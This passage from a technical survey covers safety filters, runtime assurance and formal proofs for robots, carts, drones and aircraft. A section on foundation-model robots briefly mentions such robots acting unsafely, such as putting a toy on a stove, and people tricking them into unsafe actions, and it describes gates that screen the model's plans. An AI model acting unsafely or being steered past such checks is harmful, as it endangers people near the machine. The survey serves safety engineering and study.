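| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, target error rate 20% | 36 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, target error rate 10% | 20 | 0.8 |

The adaptive filter is clearly better than the fixed threshold, though both prevent the car from reaching most of its goals. But the table uses the learned value function to classify steps as unsafe, so it does not count collisions. The theorem has the same limitation. If the network mistakes a glass door for open floor, Q and R will both be high as the car approaches. Because they agree, the filter records no error and the allowance doesn't grow. The method corrects a value function that is inconsistent from one step to the next, but it can't detect a consistent mistake. Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft guarantee.

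### Robots driven by foundation models

*Foundation models* are large neural networks trained on broad collections of text, images and other data. Robots use them to follow spoken instructions, recognise unfamiliar objects and, in some designs, choose every movement. These robots can cause harm without breaking any physical limit, for instance by putting a soft toy on a hot stove. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond alignment* that robots need several layers of context-aware safeguards because people can trick them into unsafe actions.

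*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case and distinguishes three kinds of safety. *Action safety* means respecting physical constraints, such as avoiding collisions and staying within joint limits. *Decision safety* means that an action makes sense in its context, and *human-centred safety* means that people find the robot predictable and trustworthy. A collision filter cannot detect when handing over a knife is dangerous, and a language model that can is too slow to prevent a collision.

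Kim and colleagues propose two gates for a robot controlled by a foundation model. A decision gate screens each plan and can require a new one, and an action gate then checks the individual commands against physical limits. They object to training the model itself to behave safely instead, because when such training fails in an unfamiliar situation, nothing checks the model's decision before it reaches the motors. Another alternative is a single learned safeguard for all three kinds of safety, but real data contains few catastrophic failures for it to learn from.

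This division makes sense because it preserves the proof where one is possible. The action gate can be an ordinary safety filter, with a guarantee against collisions that holds whatever the foundation model outputs. The decision gate has only test results, with no comparable proof, because nobody has a complete list of the things a robot should not put on a stove.

Foundation models can also help choose the recovery action. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, which prepares fallback plans while a robot works normally. For a drone, a model that processes both images and text marks possible landing sites, such as empty flat roofs, in the camera image. A language model lists about ten general dangers, such as high temperature or nearby people. When a monitor raises an alarm, the software compares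 descriptions of the surroundings with this list and plans a route around the dangerous areas to one of the stored sites.

The preparation is necessary because the models are slow. On the drone, finding landing sites took 5.8 seconds and listing dangers took 4 to 16 seconds, depending on the model. After an alarm, checking a description took about a hundredth of a second and planning the route took 1.3 seconds. A drone flying at 10 m/s covers 13 metres during that planning, so it still needs a proven short-term action, such as braking to a hover, until the route is ready.

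The image model sometimes proposed landing sites next to people or cars, so the second check has to catch these mistakes. In data from a four-legged ANYmal robot in a room under construction, the best version of the check recognised 82% of the unsafe descriptions and wrongly rejected 2% of the safe ones. Two other versions, built on different text models, recognised 59% and 51% of the unsafe descriptions. The version that recognised 59% did best on simulated boats, with 97%, so engineers can't rely on results from one setting when they choose a version for another.

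FORTRESS tries other sites if it finds no safe route to the first, but it does not guarantee that any of them will work. A stricter, gatekeeper-style rule would allow the drone to continue its task only while it has a checked route to a checked site. The proof would then cover the flight to the roof, but the judgement that the roof is safe to land on would still come from the language models.

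## From the proof to the physical machine

Suppose the barrier filter for the cart uses α = 20 per second and runs ten times a second. When the cart is 1.1 metres from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, the barrier condition barely allows it to coast. Under continuous control, the filter would start braking an instant later. A digital filter holds its command until the next cycle, and by then the cart is 0.9 metres from the wall, too close to stop. It hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s, even though the barrier is valid and the brakes work.

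### The margin for sampled control

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, calculate the margin that prevents this. Let T be the time between commands, and let η be a bound on how sharply h can curve downwards in that time, so that d²h/dt² ≥ −η whatever the command. If h and dh/dt are the values at the moment of sampling, then s seconds later

h(s) ≥ h + s·dh/dt − ηs²/2.

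The filter may therefore pass a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −(γ/T)h + Tη/2,

where the designer chooses γ between 0 and 1. Substituting this into the first inequality gives

h(s) ≥ (1 − γs/T)h + ηs(T − s)/2,

and neither term is negative before the next sample. (Breeden's group count h ≤ 0 as safe, so their own formulas have the opposite signs.)

For the cart's barrier p − v²/4, the worst command is full acceleration, which gives η = 4 m/s². With T = 0.1 seconds, the margin Tη/2 is 0.2 m/s. With γ = 1, a cart moving at 2 m/s must now brake at 1.2 m/s² or more when it is 1.1 metres from the wall, and it may coast only while it is at least 1.22 metres away. The exact limit for coasting is 1.2 metres, so the formula keeps the cart 2 centimetres farther away than necessary. In general, the margin increases the required distance by ηT²/(2γ), an amount that falls to a quarter when the filter runs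 twice as fast.

Inside that strip no command satisfies the condition, because full braking can at best hold the moving cart's h constant. The theorem that guarantees a solution assumes some braking strength to spare, and the cart has none at the edge of its largest region. Here the designer can order full braking, since h doesn't curve downwards under that command.

Breeden and colleagues compared their margin with older ones on a simulated wheeled robot that had to steer around an obstacle with a 10-unit radius. The table gives the smallest reduction in the safe region, measured in h, that each method can achieve.

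| Margin based on | T = 0.1 s | T = 0.01 s | T = 0.001 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier exponential bound | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 | 0.010 |
| Largest speed of the state | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0054 |
| Second derivative of h | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

The exponential bound is also a correct theorem, but at ten commands a second it rules out every place the robot could reach. In a corridor 0.3 units wide, the robots that used the second derivative got through and the others stopped.

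*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) changes what the filter compares by predicting h at the next sample and limiting how far it can fall from its current value. This works even for a barrier on distance alone, because a command held for a whole interval changes the position. The method's margin grows in proportion to T rather than T². *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) instead accepts a slightly larger region and proves that the machine stays in it if the sampling errors are small enough. Because the machine may slightly cross the original boundary, this suits a preferred distance better than a wall.

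A recovery action has the same problem, since the computer also executes it in steps. In *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020) therefore simulate the backup controller as the hardware will run it, holding each command until the next update. The states from which this stepwise recovery succeeds form a controlled invariant set. Borquez's small robot, which still hit obstacles, had no such check.

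### Rounding, solvers and software faults

A solver for quadratic programs stops when its answer is within a set tolerance. If it may miss the barrier condition by ε, the filter guarantees only dh/dt ≥ −αh − ε, and h can fall to −ε/α. With a tolerance of 0.001 m/s and α = 1 per second, h can fall one millimetre below zero. Adding ε to the right-hand side of the condition given to the solver ensures that the original condition still holds despite this error. A worse failure occurs when the solver returns nothing before the deadline, so the software needs a default command, normally the recovery action.

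Ordinary rounding errors are far smaller and rarely matter while the machine is running. They matter more in a proof, because rounding can make a computed region appear to fit inside the constraint set when it does not.

Software faults can cause errors much larger than any safety margin. A timer that counts hundredths of a second in a signed 32-bit integer overflows after 248 days, and a monitor that relies on it might then treat an expired command as fresh. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of NASA recommendations, requires monitors to be free of buffer and floating-point overflows. Faults in new flight software still cause crashes. The president of General Atomics traced the April 2026 crash of a YFQ-42 drone to a glitch in its newly designed autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

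Correct software can also enforce an incomplete specification. Suppose the cart carries a crate, and the friction coefficient between them is 0.15. The crate starts to slide when the cart brakes harder than about 1.5 m/s². Full braking at 2 m/s² keeps the cart off the wall, as proved, but the crate may slide off and hit someone. Brat and Pai ask engineers to include the monitor's contribution to hazards in the safety analysis. That analysis should also cover the recovery action, but it can only include hazards that somebody thinks of.

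### Hybrid programs in KeYmaera X

People also make mistakes in proofs. A *theorem prover* is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for *hybrid programs*, which combine a computer's discrete decisions with continuous motion. For the cart, such a program repeats two steps any number of times:

1. Choose any command u that passes the filter's check, or full braking.
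2. Move according to dp/dt = −v and dv/dt = u for at most T seconds.

The safety claim has the form

p ≥ v²/4 → [program] p ≥ 0.

The square brackets mean "after every possible run". A run may stop at any moment during the motion, so the claim covers the times between samples as well. It also covers every task controller, because step 1 allows any choice that passes the check. The designer must supply an invariant, here p ≥ v²/4 for an approaching cart. The prover then reduces the program to inequalities between real numbers, and a separate decision procedure checks whether they hold.

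An attempted proof can expose a gap in a plausible check. Suppose the filter passes u whenever the cart could still stop safely from its state at the end of the interval. A cart 1 millimetre from the wall and moving towards it at 5 cm/s can stop within 0.6 millimetres. If u brakes it at only 1 m/s² for a tenth of a second, the cart needs 1.25 millimetres to stop, and would then reverse and end the interval back where it started. The filter passes u because that final state is safe, but the cart hits the wall before it can stop. The bump, at 2 cm/s, does no damage, but it makes the safety claim false, so KeYmaera X cannot prove the claim until the designer adds a check at the moment the cart stops.

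Engineers have used this logic on air traffic control, train control and ground robots. With a finished proof, they must still trust that the prover's core and arithmetic procedure are correct, that the equations of motion are accurate, and that the installed controller matches the program.

### Certificates for zonotopes

KeYmaera X's general arithmetic procedure becomes too slow for regions in many dimensions. Numerical tools for reachable sets are fast, but they round their results and nobody has verified their code. In *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026), a numerical tool finds the region and KeYmaera X checks it.

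The regions are *zonotopes*, sets of the form c + Gλ, where c is the centre, G is a matrix and every entry of λ lies between −1 and 1. In the plane, a zonotope is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel and equal. The numerical tool proposes a zonotope of states and commands. The KeYmaera X proof then requires that the motion satisfy the constraints throughout each interval, and that some new command put the machine back in the proposed set at the end of the interval. The machine may leave the set between samples.

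To prove these facts, the prover encloses the motion in a *Taylor model*, a polynomial plus an interval for the error. This turns each fact into a question of whether one zonotope lies inside another. The zonotope c + Gλ lies inside b + Hμ if there are a matrix Γ and a vector β with

HΓ = G,  Hβ = b − c,

and, in every row, the absolute values of the entries of Γ and β add up to at most 1. Finding Γ and β requires an optimisation program, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

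In one dimension, the interval 1 ± 0.5 lies inside 1.1 ± 0.8, with Γ = 0.625 and β = 0.125, which add up to 0.75. If the solver returns 0.62 for Γ, the first equation is off by 0.004. The method allows this error if the sum is at least 0.005 below 1. The solver can therefore use fast, rounded arithmetic without weakening the proof.

Neither worked example includes a complete proof. Hellwig and colleagues checked by eye, on a plot, that the zonotopes fit, although their theorem provides for a formal check. In one example, a 1-kilogram mass receives a new command every 0.1 seconds and faces disturbances of up to 0.1 m/s². Such a disturbance can change the mass's speed by 0.01 m/s between commands, but the printed error bound allows only 0.0000001 m/s, so it covers only the undisturbed mass. This fault is in the example and doesn't affect the general rules.

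### NASA's model of Simplex

Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, formalised the Simplex design at NASA in another theorem prover, PVS. Their rule applies to any pair of controllers. Let S be the safety property, M the condition under which the task controller may continue, and G the condition that the recovery controller needs at the handover. A designer who proves three things gets safety for the whole system:

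- At the start, S holds, and so does M or G.
- If the task controller runs from a safe state, with M checked at least every τ seconds, then S holds throughout and M or G holds whenever it stops.
- From any state with G, the recovery controller maintains S for as long as it runs.

For the cart, S is p ≥ 0 and G is p ≥ v²/4. M is a larger distance that also leaves room for a tenth of a second of full acceleration. At 2 m/s, it is 1.42 metres. The task controller can be a neural network, because the proof relies only on a limit on its acceleration.

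Slagel and colleagues applied the rule to a vehicle that must stop short of a wall, and found the longest allowable time between checks while constructing the proof. But the paper's formula for the switching position subtracts a time from a speed, so it cannot be right in all units. The published proof files are a better starting point for anyone who wants to use the example. The rule does not cover the return to the task controller. Slagel and colleagues only sketch conditions for that return, and they set aside the difficulties of industrial deployment.

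Neither prover checks the compiled code or the processor it runs on. Brat and Pai recommend tracing every requirement to the code that implements it and back. They also recommend supporting this link with a structured argument and test evidence.

### The ground-collision system on fighter aircraft

The F-16 that recovered by itself over Arizona had the *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, or Auto GCAS. The system compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the flight controls roll the aircraft upright and pull up (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*).

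The height this takes corresponds to the cart's stopping distance. Suppose an aircraft dives at 45 degrees and 250 m/s, and the recovery pulls five times the force of gravity. The aircraft follows an arc with a radius of about 1,600 metres and loses about 470 metres before it levels out. If it first needs a second to roll upright, it loses another 180 metres. Like the stopping distance, the height lost in the arc grows with the square of the speed.

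Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, so an early pull-up could ruin a mission or make pilots switch the system off. Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, requires the system to activate only when a collision would otherwise follow, and to prevent that collision. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed the system with Lockheed Martin, says that it starts the recovery "at the last instant" (AFRL). A larger buffer would protect better against errors in the map or in satellite positioning, but would cause more needless interventions.

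NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that, by Lockheed Martin's count, a ground collision avoidance system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since 2014, and that Israel will now install it. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports that the system also saved three F-22s, one of them flown by a pilot who became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. Popular Science describes a case in which a pilot passed out over Nevada and the system took over at a height of about 2,600 feet.

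These are strong individual cases because an unconscious pilot could not have pulled up. But the counts include only successes, and we would also need the number of failed recoveries and needless pull-ups to calculate a failure rate. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of the F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground.

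There is better evidence about failures for a version that NASA designed for light aircraft. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested it in more than 60,000 simulated situations. It prevented a crash in 98.5% of them but failed in roughly 900. They also replayed over 8,000 real flights, and the system would have intervened unnecessarily on more than 30% of them.

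Most of the false alarms occurred near airports, since a landing is a deliberate descent to the ground. The software suppresses interventions around runways, but this sometimes failed, and practice for emergency landings also triggered the system. At least one false alarm came from faulty altitude data in the recorded flight. Hook and colleagues conclude that this version needs further tuning. Wider suppression zones would reduce the false alarms but leave aircraft unprotected over a larger area.

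### Stopping near people

Factories have had standard recovery actions for decades. The machine-safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three *stop categories*. In category 0, the machine cuts power to its motors at once. In category 1, it brakes under control and cuts the power when it has stopped. In category 2, it brakes under control but keeps the power on. A cart that brakes with its motor would coast into the wall after a category 0 stop unless it had separate brakes that engage when the power goes off.

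How far from a person the stop must begin follows from the *protective separation distance*. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, which ISO has since merged into its main standard for industrial robots, gives it as

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r.

The person approaches at v_h, by default 1.6 m/s, while the robot reacts for T_r seconds and brakes for T_s. The robot keeps moving at speed v_r during the reaction time and then travels a distance B while braking. C is how far a person can reach into the monitored area before the sensors respond, and the Z terms cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

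The following table applies the formula to the cart, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a total of 20 centimetres for the last three terms.

| Cart's speed | Person's movement | Cart's movement | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1.76 m | 1.20 m | 3.16 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.96 m | 0.35 m | 1.51 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.56 m | 0.11 m | 0.87 m |

At every speed, the person's movement accounts for more than half of the distance, so the formula is only as reliable as its assumption about how fast people move. That assumption is a reasonable worst case of the kind used in road traffic, but it does not cover a running person. If somebody runs at the cart at 4 m/s from 3.16 metres away, they meet after 0.56 seconds, while the cart is still moving at about 1.1 m/s.

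### Guidance for aircraft and standards for balancing robots

Aviation engineers call the combination of a monitor and a recovery function *runtime assurance*. The industry standard ASTM F3269-21 sets requirements for it, and Brat and Pai's recommendations mostly agree with the standard. They recommend a monitor that is simpler than the function it checks and as independent of that function as possible. The recovery function must be correct and safe from every viable state in which the monitor may trigger it, and the operating conditions assumed in the design must match the real ones.

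Brat and Pai disagree with the ASTM standard about the task controller. The standard promotes runtime assurance for functions that have not gone through traditional approval, although it warns designers not to use it to make up for poor design. Brat and Pai insist that the usual obligations remain. In theory, a filter's proof makes those obligations unnecessary because it holds for any command the task controller sends. In an aircraft, however, the filter and the task controller may share a processor, and a task controller that overloads it can make the filter miss its deadline. Brat and Pai's caution seems justified unless the designer has also proved that the task controller cannot interfere with the filter.

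Standards for robots that have to balance are less mature. A category 0 stop makes a standing humanoid fall. After a category 2 stop, it stays upright only while its balance software works, so that software is part of the safety system. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that Agility Robotics' latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner. This is a compromise between the two stops, since a kneeling robot has less far to fall if it then loses power.

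The first international standard for legged robots, a China-led effort, came out by September 2026 (吴, 2026, *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*). Its tests measure performance on stairs, slopes and obstacles (Jin, 2026, *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*), but a robot that climbs stairs well may still be dangerous to someone standing below it.

China has also issued six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. The Beijing Daily article *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that the standards advise a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, require the robot to recompute its whole-body motion at least every 20 milliseconds, and recommend that the joint controllers update every millisecond. For a robot with its mass 1 metre above the floor, the distance from the foot's pressure point to the capture point grows by 6% in 20 milliseconds, compared with 37% in 100 milliseconds.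 The fast update therefore makes balancing easier, but the reported figures do not include a guarantee that the robot can recover.

ISO has been working on a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that balance actively. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (October 2026), Koetsier still described the rules for humanoids without fences as nowhere near ready, even though manufacturers expected to deploy such robots within 18 months.

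Set against the four parts of a guarantee, these practices leave different gaps.

| Practice | Region | Recovery action | Disturbances covered | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | States from which a pull-up clears the mapped terrain | Roll upright, pull up | Depends on the buffer for map and position errors | None stated |
| Stop categories | None | Three kinds of stop | None | None |
| Separation distance | Robot at least S from any person | Protective stop | Walking speed, reaction time, sensor errors | None |
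| Runtime-assurance guidance | Left to the designer | Safe from every viable state | Foreseeable operating conditions | None stated |
| Chinese humanoid standards, published figures | Advised speed near people | None | None | None |

### Proofs about models and the world

AI safety researchers also disagree about whether any proof can make a physical machine safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems with three components: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in the model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) objects that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can model the physical world completely enough for strong guarantees to hold there. The philosopher James Fetzer made a similar objection to program verification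 in 1988.

The objection is correct about every proof described here, because no theorem about p and v can establish that the brakes work. Dalrymple's group accept this in principle, since they define their guarantees relative to the world model. The remaining dispute is whether anyone can make a model good enough for the property in question and notice when it stops being good enough.

For narrow physical properties, engineers can largely check whether a machine behaves as its model assumes. *ModelPlex*, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, uses a proved model to derive a monitor that tests the running machine. If successive measurements pass the test, the machine has moved as the model allows, and the theorem applies to that step. For example, if a cart moving at 2 m/s brakes at 1 m/s² on a floor whose slope adds or removes at most 0.4 m/s², its speed a tenth of a second later must be between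 1.86 and 1.94 m/s. A reading of 1.97 m/s means that the floor is too steep or the brakes are too weak, so the monitor triggers the recovery action.

The alarm can come too late. If the extra push of 0.7 m/s² continues, the cart needs 1.49 metres to stop, but at the edge of a region designed for 0.4 m/s² it has only 1.21 metres left. Some assumptions are also not tested until the machine depends on them. Brakes worn down to 1.5 m/s² pass every check while the cart coasts or brakes gently, so the operator has to test them separately, and a brake that passes that test may still fail later the same day.

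Still, the claim "the cart does not hit this wall" depends on only a few assumptions, about the floor, the brakes, the sensors, the timing and the wall staying where it is. Engineers can measure each of them and add a margin. The assumptions behind "the robot never harms anyone" can't be listed this way, because that claim would require a model of everything people might do around the robot. Dickson's objection is much stronger against this second claim, and a larger proof would not answer it.
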